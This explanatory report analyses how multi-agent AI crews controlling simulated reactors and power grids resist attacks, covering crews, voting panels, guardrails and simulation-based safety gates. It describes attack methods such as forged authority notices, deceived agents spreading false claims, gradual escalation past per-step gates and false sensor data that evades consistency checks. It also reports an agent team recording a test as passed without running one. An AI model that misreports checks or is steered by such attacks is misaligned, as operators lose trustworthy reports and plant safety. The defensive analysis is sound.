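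A developer's larger models usually resist attacks better than its smaller ones. When Anthropic tested web-browsing agents before adding its safeguards, an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 12.0% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.0% against the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Schneier on Security quotes Anthropic's finding that the smaller versions of GPT-5.6 are less robust than Sol, the most capable version. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks.

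Across developers, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. A larger model would probably do better in NRT-Bench than a smaller one from the same developer, but how much better is a guess, because none of the tests above had a crew, a chain of command or a plant in trouble.

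No other group appears to have published a replication, or results for stronger models in the same control room. The 149 replayed sessions have conflicting labels, which could confuse comparisons when the data become available. The number of sessions in each configuration matches the training set in the appendix, not the test set. This did not bias the replay, because the four models had not been trained on these sessions. But a researcher who downloads the "test" set to compare a new model would get 43 other sessions, so few that a single loss changes the rate by more than two percentage points.

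The sets are not random samples either. Every usable session from the configuration in which GPT-5.4-mini did best went into the other two sets, so a new model's score on the 43 sessions could differ from the published rates just because those sessions are easier or harder.

### Why a rate per session is not an accident rate

Each of these percentages is the chance of a loss in a single attack session. To estimate accidents per year, an engineer would need at least three more numbers: how many sessions attackers attempt in a year, the share of those that reach the agents, and the chance that a lost function leads to an accident despite the protection system and the people on site. The simulation stops at the moment of the loss, so it provides no evidence on the third.

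As an invented example, suppose that attackers try ten times a year, one attempt in ten gets through, and one lost function in a hundred leads to an accident. At GPT-5.4-mini's rate of 23.7%, that gives

10 × 0.1 × 0.237 × 0.01 = 0.00237 accidents a year,

or about one in 420 years. With a thousand attempts a year, it would be one in about four years. The success rate is the same in both cases. Dziemian and colleagues give a similar warning about their own contest, whose results they describe as an upper bound on vulnerability to single messages and not as the frequency of real attacks.

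The 23.7% is an average over the mix of attacks that Lee and colleagues chose, and a real attacker would not use that mix. An attacker who had read the paper would presumably drop extraction and choose false authority, which succeeded 37.8% of the time against the same crew.

Multiplying the numbers also assumes that they are independent, but an attacker who learns that a plant is in trouble can write to the control room at that time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the relevant figure would then be the 31% from the leak sessions, though an unknown part of that 31% would have happened without an attack.

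## Does a crew of agents with independent roles resist better than one?

Every success rate in NRT-Bench comes from tests on a crew of four or five agents. Designers split the work this way partly as a defence, because an attacker who deceives one member still has to get past the others. Lee and colleagues never ran the simulated plant with a single agent, so their results can't show how much having a crew helped. They did run it with and without a safety advisor. KAERI has compared one agent with a team of three on a reactor simulator, but without an attacker.

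### The argument for a crew and the condition it needs

Suppose one agent proposes changes to the heated tank and a second has to approve them. Someone forges a maintenance note calling for a lower level. If each agent falls for such notes one time in five, and the two fail independently, both will fall for the same note one time in 25. Adding a third agent as another reviewer would reduce that to one in 125.

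This calculation works only if a note that deceived the first agent is no more likely than any other note to deceive the second. Two copies of one model reading the same note hardly meet that condition. In the extreme case, every note that deceives one also deceives the other, and the reviewer adds only delay.

Nuclear engineers call this problem common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out the emergency power of four reactors. One way to estimate the risk is to assume that some fraction of a component's failures, often about a tenth, have a cause that would also disable its twin. If a cooling pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, two independent pumps would both fail once in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 1,000, and adding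 a third identical pump hardly lowers that rate.

Plants therefore use different kinds of equipment for the same job, such as electric and steam-driven pumps, and keep backups in separate rooms. US regulators have long expected designers of digital protection systems to consider what would happen if one software fault disabled every channel.

Agents in a crew can fail together for many reasons. They may run on the same model, read the same forged document, rely on the same false gauge reading or trust the same deceived colleague. Unlike a tsunami, an attacker can also search for weak points, rewriting a message until it works on every agent.

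### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before anyone proposed crews of language models. They hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million more.

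Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

Programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes. They conclude that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, but not that multiple versions are useless.

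In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, including three of the four models in NRT-Bench. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

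Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that the average would have been less than one if the programs had failed independently.

Language models share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. This figure does not measure how often two models get the same question wrong. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. An owner who picks the two most accurate models as operator and reviewer may therefore get two that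 make similar mistakes.

The same researchers tested models as judges of one another, which is close to an advisor's job. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given too.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four got wrong. When asked again, the models tended to repeat the wrong answers they shared, so a second try would often not have exposed the mistake. With so few questions, the overlap in their errors was not statistically significant.

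None of these experiments had an attacker, and two models that share a gap in their knowledge may not be equally easy to fool. But the results mean that an owner has to demonstrate that agents fail independently, which may be impossible for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates these systems require, because joint failures would be so rare that testers could not run the system long enough to count them.

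### One agent against three on a reactor restart

Cha and colleagues had a single agent and a team of three agents each trip a simulated small reactor and restart it to full power 100 times. The procedure has 26 steps and 66 separate actions. GPT-4o played every role. In the team, a planner looked up the procedure and drafted a plan, a leader approved it or sent it back with comments, and an executor carried it out. The single agent did all of this in one long conversation.

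The single agent's completion rate was 66.12% and the team's was 78.46%. Cha and colleagues define this rate as the percentage of successful runs, but a percentage of 100 runs would be a whole number. The figures could instead be the average share of steps completed, since 1,719 and 2,040 of the 2,600 steps in 100 runs give these rates. In that case, the single agent completed about 17 of the 26 steps on average and the team about 20, and we can't tell how many runs reached full power. If the rates did count whole runs, the difference between 66 and 78 successes in 100 would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

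*Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same rates and sorts the failures into three kinds. The examples below are invented.

- Context overwriting: newer material in a long conversation displaces something the agent read earlier. The agent reads that it must withdraw the control rods in small steps, but after dozens of further readings it withdraws them too fast. Cha and colleagues attribute most of the single agent's failures to this.
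- Verification omission: the agent continues without a check that the procedure requires. It resets the trip, for instance, without confirming that all the control rods are in.
- Rejection deadlock: the leader keeps rejecting the planner's proposals until the permitted attempts run out. The leader wants the boron diluted more slowly, and the planner keeps resubmitting nearly the same plan. This caused a substantial share of the team's remaining failures, and it cannot happen to an agent that works alone.

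The ICML paper also measures efficiency by retrieval redundancy, which is how often agents look up the same material again. The single agent searched the procedures about 61 times per run, while the team searched them about 12 times because its members shared what the planner had found.

The leader probably did catch bad plans, but the team also processed 58% more text per run, so some of its advantage may come from the extra processing rather than from the separate roles. A single agent that reviewed its own plans with the same budget would have been a fairer comparison.

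An attacker could also exploit the team's new habits. A deadlock during a restart is usually harmless because the reactor just waits at low power, but a deadlock during a leak leaves the reactor without water. An attacker who can't get a harmful plan approved might instead try to get every useful one rejected. If the leader checks a plan against the page that the planner retrieved, a forged page will mislead them both.

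### What the safety advisor added

According to the NRT-Bench abstract, adding the safety advisor can lower the attackers' success rate against one model and raise it against another. In the main example, with the plant running normally and all ten optional guardrails on, the advisor cut the rate against GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised it against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. Lee and colleagues found in the logs that the Claude advisor approved many false-authority requests that the GPT advisor vetoed.

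They ran the same comparison in three other situations. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in all four.

| Situation | GPT-5.4-mini, no advisor | GPT-5.4-mini, advisor | Claude Haiku 4.5, no advisor | Claude Haiku 4.5, advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no optional guardrails | 26.4% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Normal, all ten guardrails | 20.8% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Leak, no optional guardrails | 23.6% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 33.3% |
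| Leak, all ten guardrails | 29.2% | 29.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Average | 25.0% | 22.3% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

The increase for Claude Haiku 4.5 was from 24 losses to 31 in 72 sessions. If the advisor had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear more than a fifth of the time. In the other three situations, the Claude crew did better with the advisor than without it.

GPT-5.4-mini, the model that the advisor supposedly helps, has the largest increase in the table, from 23.6% to 40.3% during the leak with no optional guardrails. With ten guardrails on, its rate fell to 1.4%, from 15 losses to one, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance alone. But during the leak, with the same ten guardrails on, the advisor made no difference to GPT-5.4-mini.

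On average, attacks succeeded about three percentage points less often with an advisor, for both models. Given the number of sessions, the true average effect could range from a reduction of about ten points to an increase of about four. The results are therefore consistent with a small benefit for both models or no benefit, and they don't show that an advisor protects one model and endangers the other.

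This was also a weak test of independent review, because all five agents, including the advisor, ran on the same model. The advisor also had no veto, except perhaps through the full set of guardrails, and those can't fully explain the 1.4% because they were also on during the leak. *Degradation and Recovery*, a set of online design notes, treats a crew's independence as compromised when its agents share one base model. By that standard, NRT-Bench has not yet tested an independent advisor.

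### Do different models fall for different attacks?

An owner could give the roles to different models instead. Lee and colleagues think the replay supports this. Of the 149 recorded sessions, 50 defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. They conclude that the models' vulnerabilities are "nearly disjoint", meaning that each model falls for mostly different attacks.

To judge that claim, one has to know what chance would produce. The four models lost 17, 13, 18 and 17 sessions. If their failures were independent, the probability that a session defeats none of them would be

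(132/149) × (136/149) × (131/149) × (132/149) ≈ 0.63,

so about 94 of the 149 sessions would defeat no model and 55 would defeat at least one. The same method gives the other expected numbers.

| Models defeated by a session | Sessions observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 93.9 |
| One | 37 | 46.0 |
| Two | 11 | 8.4 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

No session defeated all four models, which is unsurprising because chance alone would produce such a session only about once in 50 replays of the whole set. The 65 losses fell on 50 different sessions, compared with the 55 expected by chance and the 65 there would have been if no two models had lost on the same session. Thirteen sessions defeated more than one model, against about nine expected by chance. This excess could be luck, but it suggests that the models' failures overlap slightly more than chance would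 predict.

Independent failures would still be good news, because the argument for a crew depends on them. But nobody replayed the sessions twice against the same model as a control, so the replay does not show whether the choice of model matters.

If every session had a one-in-nine chance of defeating any crew, whichever model it ran on, four replays against GPT-5.4-mini would look much like the replays against four different models. About 55 sessions would succeed at least once and almost none would succeed every time. Using different models would then add nothing. But if mostly the same sessions succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini each time, the low overlap between models would reflect real differences between them. Lee and colleagues could make a rough version of this comparison from the recorded results of the original attacks.

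Research outside the control room suggests some of the differences are real. For example, the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed worked far less often against a different model than against the same one. Mixing models should therefore help against an attacker who has practiced on just one of them. But an attacker who knows the crew is mixed would look for messages that work on all its members. The 149 recorded sessions don't test this, because the attacker never faced a mixed crew.

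### When everyone has to agree

Lee and colleagues also consider a panel of all four models that allows an action only if every member agrees. They calculate that it would have blocked all 50 successful attacks, but they call this an upper bound and mention obstacles such as delay, cost and an attacker who targets the weakest member.

The calculation assumes that a panel can prevent every loss by blocking an action. During the leak, however, the crew can also lose the plant by failing to authorize safety injection. An attacker might persuade one member that the low-pressure alarm is false, and under a unanimity rule that member's refusal would block the injection.

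If all 50 losses had been of this kind, the panel would have lost the plant in all 50 sessions, a third of the total and about three times the rate for any single model. The paper does not separate losses caused by harmful actions from those caused by missing ones, so the panel's real success rate could be well above zero.

Any voting rule involves this trade-off. The next table illustrates it with invented rates. Each of four agents independently approves 10% of harmful actions and refuses 10% of necessary ones.

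| Approvals required | Panel allows a harmful action | Panel blocks a necessary action |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 34.4% | 0.01% |
| Two of four | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Three of four | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| All four | 0.01% | 34.4% |

A single agent would make each mistake 10% of the time, so a panel that requires two or three approvals does better in both columns. Many reactor protection systems use a similar rule for their sensors. They have four channels and trip when any two detect a problem, so one faulty channel can neither shut down the reactor nor prevent a shutdown. The panel's figures would be worse if its members tended to make the same mistakes.

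Unanimity works best where disagreement has a safe outcome. Knight and Leveson mention that Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the controls for the slats and flaps, and backup procedures let the aircraft land without them.

A reactor in trouble has no equivalent of a red signal, because the core still needs cooling after shutdown. An owner could require two approvals to start safety injection and four to stop it. But stopping it is sometimes right, and then one deceived member could again prevent it.

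### How one deceived agent can mislead the rest

Even agents that run on different models depend on one another's reports. If the reactor operator in NRT-Bench believes a forged notice, it may repeat it on the crew's internal message system, which the attacker can't reach directly. The forged claim then looks to the safety advisor like a colleague's report, and the optional signature check on outside messages no longer applies. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a single planted message spread through a group of agents, but they don't say how often this happened in their own crews.

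False reports can also arise without an attacker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examines a published log from a team of agents repairing a program's graphical interface. A planner assigned work to three kinds of helper, and the last handover was a report from the agent that ran the program. The team recorded its check of the repair as passed, although the log contains no completed test of the interface.

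The equivalent in a plant would be a field operator that reports a valve closed without checking it. The senior operator and the advisor would then both make decisions as if the valve were closed. KAERI's earlier system made false reports like this while following a reactor procedure.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, describes other ways a group of agents at a nuclear plant could go wrong. Agents can give answers that are already out of date, and agents in separate discussions can form different beliefs about the state of the plant. For example, one group may count on a pump that another knows is out of service. The paper draws on research into human conversation and teamwork, not on an experiment, and its agents only support human operators.

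Two of Hildebrandt's problems apply directly to independent review. Agents tend to adopt one another's way of describing a situation, so they can agree without any of them checking the evidence. And if an agent is slow or has stopped responding, the others may take its silence for consent. An attacker might exploit this by keeping the advisor busy with harmless questions while the rest of the crew decides.

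Hildebrandt proposes that an agent with nothing to add send an explicit "pass", that every reading include its time, and that one agent be assigned to challenge unsupported claims. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends linking every claim that something was tested to a record of the test, which the planner reads directly. A control room could similarly give the advisor the valve's position from the instruments and the original outside message with its sender, instead of the reactor operator's summary of both. The advisor would still depend on the instruments, but no longer on a colleague who may have been deceived.

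## Can checks outside the model stop a bad order?

An attacker can persuade a safety advisor that runs on a language model. Many designers therefore require every order to pass checks outside the model before it reaches the plant. These checks run on ordinary software, which doesn't respond to persuasion.

A guardrail is a layer of rules around the model that allows, changes or blocks messages and actions. Many guardrails check what the model writes, such as whether it cites a procedure. A deterministic gate tests the action itself, using fixed rules or a physical calculation, and always gives the same answer for the same order and plant data.

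Suppose a forged maintenance note leads the agent supervising the heated tank to order a level of 1.2 metres, which is below the top of the heater at 1.3 metres. A guardrail might check that the agent has cited a procedure for changing the level, but the agent could cite one from the forged note. A gate that compares the ordered level with the height of the heater would block the order regardless of what was in the note.

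### What the ten guardrails check

The ten optional guardrails in NRT-Bench, numbered G1 to G10, mostly concern who is acting and in what form:

- G4 is the signature check on outside messages, and G8 limits how many messages a sender may send.
- G1 checks whether a crew member's role permits an action of that authority class. G2 requires a second crew member for the higher classes, and G3 gives the safety advisor a separate channel for vetoes.
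- G5 requires a procedure citation, and G6 requires a disclosure when somebody escalates a matter as urgent.
- G7 blocks any attempt to silence a forbidden alarm or bypass a safety system, and G9 blocks changes to procedure documents.
- G10 switches on the other nine together.

G7 and G9 are deterministic but add little, because the authority table already returns DENY for the same actions in every run. G2 and G3 rely on other agents, which run on the same model as the agent they check. A citation is weak evidence that an action is right. Some attackers tried to get the crew to cite an emergency procedure that didn't fit the situation. The plant lost a safety function in 14% of those sessions with GPT-5.4-mini and 16% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

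None of the ten checks calculates what an action would do to the plant. If an authorized operator gives a dangerous order in the correct format, only another agent or the approval console can stop it.

### What they achieved

With all ten guardrails on, the average rate of successful attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4-mini and rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect depends on the model, not the configuration, but their results contradict this. The table shows the change in each situation, in percentage points.

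| Situation | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with advisor | −16.7 | +9.8 |
| Normal, no advisor | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| Leak, with advisor | −11.1 | 0 |
| Leak, no advisor | +5.6 | +3.6 |
| Average | −6.9 | +2.1 |

Both models did better with the guardrails in some situations and worse in others. The paper's text partly obscures this because it mistakenly reports GPT-5.4-mini's 11.1-point fall under the leak scenario without an advisor, where the rate rose.

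Only one of the eight changes is clearly larger than chance would produce. With the plant running normally and an advisor present, GPT-5.4-mini's losses fell from 13 in 72 sessions (18.1%) to one in 72 (1.4%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in a thousand such comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini's average improvement depends heavily on this result. In the other three situations combined, its loss rate fell only from about 30% to 26%, which could easily be luck. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the true average effect could be anything from a reduction of about six percentage points to an increase of about ten.

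There is fairly good evidence that guardrails helped one model in one situation, but only weak evidence that they harmed the other model. It is unclear which guardrails helped, because Lee and colleagues report results only with all the guardrails on or all of them off. They list a separate set of 128 sessions for testing guardrails but give no results from it. They credit G7 with making pressuriser alarms hard to mask, but the figure behind this claim combines sessions with G7 on and off.

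Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails helped Claude Haiku 4.5 less because they react only to recognizable structures, such as action requests and citations. The Claude crew may have expressed more of its harmful decisions in loose prose, which the rules could not classify. Lee and colleagues call this plausible but don't say how often it happened.

According to the paper, however, the software assigns an authority class to every action, even with the optional guardrails off, and refuses any action that names no plant system, so prose alone should not be able to move a valve. One agent's prose could persuade another to issue a proper command, but the guardrails could then check that command. The crew could also discuss a leak instead of acting on it, which would explain some losses during the leak. But the largest increase for Claude Haiku 4.5 came while the plant was running normally,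 when a loss requires somebody to act. Escaping the guardrails would at most make them useless. It wouldn't explain why the crew did worse with them, which could be due to chance alone.

Lee and colleagues are more convincing when they say that nobody can certify guardrails separately from the model inside them. A rule about citations, for example, can only be as reliable as the model is at citing.

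### How a gate tests an order

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, describes a gate that tests the consequences of a language model's orders. The plant is a simulated distillation column, a tall vessel that separates two liquids by boiling. The lighter liquid leaves at the top, and the initial targets are 99% of it in the top product and 1% in the bottom product. Every five minutes, the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, may change these targets, and conventional controllers adjust the flows to reach them. The gate enforces nine limits, including a maximum of 3% of the lighter liquid in the bottom product.

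The steps below apply this design to invented readings. The flow of liquid into the column has just increased by 20%, and the share of lighter liquid at the bottom has gradually risen to 2.5%. The agent's last target, which the gate accepted, was also 2.5%.

1. The agent mistakes the drift for a new normal and proposes a target of 4%.
2. The gate copies the present state of the plant into a simulation and runs it 30 minutes ahead with the new target. The simulated controllers work as usual, and the inflow stays at its current value.
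3. The gate compares the simulated readings with all nine limits. The lighter liquid at the bottom passes 3% after four minutes. The gate flags any violation in the first five minutes separately, because the agent would have no further turn in which to prevent it.
4. The gate blocks the proposal and sends the controllers the last accepted target, 2.5%. It records the limit that failed and the size of the violation. If the simulation had crashed, the gate would have blocked the proposal for that reason.

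This gate resembles the validator loop that researchers have used to correct an agent's unintentional mistakes, but it supplies the replacement target itself. An engineer can repeat the gate's calculation later and get the same answer.

Rosenthal's agent made this kind of mistake without being attacked. In 6 of 10 runs at one operating point, it followed the drifting plant instead of holding the specification. The gate reduced the median error there from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.5 to 0.77, where error measures how far and how long the product was off target. Conventional control scored about 0.38 on a wider set of similar tests.

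A clearer instruction worked better than the gate in this case. When Rosenthal added one line to the prompt, the agent kept to the specification in all ten runs. However, an attacker might be able to override that line in a way that would not work on the gate.

### The gate depends on its model of the plant

A grid operator can use the same method before opening a line or changing a generator's output. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, states the rule formally:

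G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and f(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0.

Here x is the present state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f(x, a) is the state that the simulation predicts, and S is the set of safe states. In a safe state, the network is in one piece, no line carries more than its rating, every generator is within its range, and not too many customers have lost power. The gate releases the command only if G is 1. Otherwise it blocks the command, lists the limits it would break, and refers the matter to a person or a separately certified controller.

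Rafy tested the gate on a standard model grid with 14 junctions and 20 lines and transformers. In 500 simulated attacks, 421 of the proposed actions were unsafe. A command-format check stopped none of them, because they were all correctly formatted. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the prompt let 210 through, and the gate let none through.

A random program set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time generated the proposals, so the experiment provides no evidence about how easily an attack can mislead a language model. The zero was also to be expected, because the gate and the scoring program used the same simulation and limits and therefore had to agree on which actions were unsafe. As Rafy acknowledges, the result confirms only that the software applies its own rule correctly.

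In a second experiment, the gate's information was slightly wrong. When the power drawn at each junction differed from the gate's figures by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the lines could carry 20% less than the gate's figures showed, it accepted 30.1%. For example, if the gate's figures list a line's capacity as 100 megawatts but the line can carry only 80, the gate will accept an action that puts 90 megawatts on it.

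A gate also misses any hazard its designers left out. Rafy's simulation doesn't cover voltage or cascades, in which one failed line overloads the next. Similarly, a gate on the tank that checks temperature and level but has no record of the heater's height would approve the order for 1.2 metres.

Kim and colleagues at KAERI use a language model to try to catch risks that fixed rules miss. Their system puts each step of a reactor procedure through two gates. The feasibility gate confirms that the equipment works. The safety gate then applies fixed rules, such as limits on core temperature, and uses a language model to judge whether the planned actions look risky as a whole. If a step fails at either gate, a planner replaces it or adds other steps before it, and the revised plan goes through both gates again.

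The system behaved as intended in three demonstrations. It carried out an acceptable plan, switched to other equipment when a component was out of service, and added stabilizing steps when conditions were unsteady. None of the demonstrations included an attacker, and three are too few to estimate a failure rate. The safety gate also includes a language model, which an attacker could deceive. If the fixed rules always override that model, the attacker couldn't get a forbidden action approved, but could get approval for a harmful action that the rules don't cover.

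### Small steps and missing steps

A gate that checks one order at a time can miss a harmful sequence. When Rosenthal's agent began to follow the drifting column, each early target was only slightly worse than the last, and every 30-minute simulation stayed within all nine limits. The gate intervened only when the column was close to a limit. By then, its fallback, the last accepted target, was well off specification, so the gate could contain the drift but not undo it. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked for recovery returned to specification within the hour. An attacker could exploit this weakness by escalating gradually.

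When a plant is already outside its limits, the first steps of a recovery may still leave it there. *SiLR* describes a gate for overloaded power lines that allows such steps. It allows an action if no additional line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and an action would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total would fall from 20 to 19.1, so a gate that checked only the total would allow the action. *SiLR*'s gate would block it because the first overload nearly doubles. In 120 attacks of this type, a gate based on the total allowed 43 and *SiLR*'s gate allowed none.

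However, the 5% allowance applies to each step, so an overload could grow by nearly half over eight steps (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48) without breaking the rule. A designer could prevent this by also comparing each step with the initial state.

Some attacks need no harmful order, such as persuading a crew not to authorize safety injection during a leak. A gate that only checks proposed orders has nothing to check in these cases. Even when it blocks a bad order, it does not issue the order the plant needs.

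*SiLR* recorded no successful attacks in 60 episodes, but it counts an attack as successful only if the grid ends up worse than it would have been without any intervention, or if the agent reports a recovery that hasn't happened. In half the episodes, the attacker told the agent to stall by making changes too small to matter. If an agent obeyed and left the lines overloaded, the attack would still count as a failure.

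A gate could look for missing actions by regularly simulating what happens if nobody acts, and raising an alarm if the simulation breaches a limit. The alarm would alert the crew that they need to act, but somebody would still have to choose the right action. "Send nothing" and "repeat the last target" are also poor fallbacks for a reactor that is losing water.

### When the agent and the gate share false data

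In other *SiLR* episodes, the attacker gave the agent false readings, but the gate still read the true state of the simulated grid. A real gate usually relies on the same sensors and records as the agent, so one forged reading can mislead both.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tests this case on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The operator limits how much power each may export, because too much raises the voltage above the legal maximum of 1.05 times its nominal value. An agent handles requests to relax these limits. The gate estimates the current state of the grid, simulates the request and approves it if the voltage stays below the maximum.

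The estimate depends partly on readings that the solar installations send through their manufacturers' internet services. In Xia's experiment, the attacker controls those readings and knows how the operator's model works, but can't alter the utility's own sensors or customers' smart meters.

Operators already check whether their readings are consistent by fitting an estimate of the grid's state to all of them and looking for large residuals, the differences between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts. In a linear approximation, adding false data a to the readings shifts the estimate by Ka and the residuals by (I − HK)a, where H is the matrix that predicts the readings from the state, K is the matrix that calculates the estimate from the readings, and I is the identity matrix. The attacker looks for an a that changes the estimate a lot and the residuals very little.

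This was easy with the solar readings because few other sensors measured the same thing. Typically, only about 1% of a change in an installation's reported power showed up in its own residual. In the median case, the attacker changed no reported solar voltage by more than about half a per cent.

Even with the consistency test, the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests in this test when under attack. It would have rejected 99% of them without the attack. Asking the solar installations for their voltages again hardly helped, since the attacker could give the same false answer twice.

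Xia's remedy checks the result against evidence the attacker doesn't control. The new gate takes readings from four smart meters at points where the request should raise the voltage most, adds the predicted rise to each, and rejects the request if any total exceeds 1.05. For example, suppose false data puts the present voltage at 1.030 and the predicted rise is 0.012. The ordinary gate calculates 1.042 and approves the request. If a smart meter reads 1.045, the new gate calculates 1.057 and rejects it. If no total exceeds 1.05, the new gate first applies a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual rise with the predicted one. With both checks, it approved only 3.1% of unsafe requests.

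The gate has to let the independent readings overrule the others. When Xia added the same four readings to the general estimate, they removed only about a sixth of the attacker's distortion at the metered points, because the false solar readings still skewed the estimate. With both methods tuned to the same target for rejecting safe requests, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests using the estimate and 8% using the direct meter check.

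An attacker who adapted to the new gate found another weakness. The simulation used the solar installations' own reports to calculate how much more power they could export. The attacker reported that they were already near full output, which made the predicted rise look small, and the gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia corrected this by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set. The adapted attacks then succeeded 20% of the time, mostly on requests that would exceed the voltage limit only slightly.

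That is much better than 95%, but it comes from searching a fixed set of attacks on one simulated grid. The first version of the remedy also looked secure until somebody designed an attack against it.

Shared evidence can also be wrong without an attacker. In some of Xia's tests, the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases. In these cases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved gate approved 12%. The smart meters helped less here because the same records also list each meter's phase.

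### Would the agents have checked for themselves?

Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) did better than the ordinary gate. Xia had expected language models to fail like the gate, because their tools gave them the same estimate. But the models could also read the smart meters, and they did so in 89 to 100% of episodes without being told to. When they received false solar data but no persuasive message, they caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests.

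When the attacker added a note saying that no verification was necessary, Haiku fully approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. The improved gate stopped all three. The numbers are small and the attacker did not adapt to how the agents checked, so these results don't show that a current model is safe without a gate. They do suggest that independent readings help the agent as well as the gate.

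In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring the gate's approval did not reduce violations, because nearly all of them were cases the gate had wrongly approved. The requirement still prevents an attacker from talking the agent out of using the gate.

### What a strict gate costs

A designer can make a gate safer by tightening its limits, but the gate then rejects more of the orders the plant needs. The table shows this trade-off in Xia's tests. A margin of 0.5% means the gate rejects any order predicted to bring the voltage within 0.5% of its limit.

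| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no margin | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary, 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary, 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| With one smart meter | 19% | 11% |
| With four smart meters | 3% | 22% |
| With sixteen smart meters | 0.2% | 37% |

These rejection rates are higher than most operators would see, because Xia chose safe requests within 1% of the limit. Even so, independent evidence clearly adds more safety than a wider margin does for each safe request wrongly rejected. Better meters would reduce wrong rejections further, since many of them come from small errors in the readings.

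A check with a strict limit in the wrong place can stop a plant altogether. Rosenthal's gate blocked 590 of the 1,839 proposals in 200 runs, 534 of them because the target purity of 99% was also the upper limit. The conventional controllers normally settle above their target by a few hundredths of a percentage point or less, so the gate treated ordinary operation as a violation.

The blocks had different effects. In 318 cases, the gate replaced an off-target proposal with the correct specification, which improved control. In 221, the agent proposed the correct specification, and the gate rejected it and then sent the same value as the fallback. The other 51 blocks ended the run at the first proposal because the gate had no earlier target to fall back on. All 50 runs at one operating point ended this way, although the agent usually behaved well there. Rosenthal suggests setting the target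 slightly inside the limit but has not tested this.

An overly strict gate can also block recovery. *SiLR* compared its gate with one that allows an action only if that action ends every violation at once. Of 21 recoveries that needed several steps, the strict gate allowed none and *SiLR*'s gate allowed all. The equivalent in a control room would be a gate that blocks an order to start one cooling pump because the reactor needs two.

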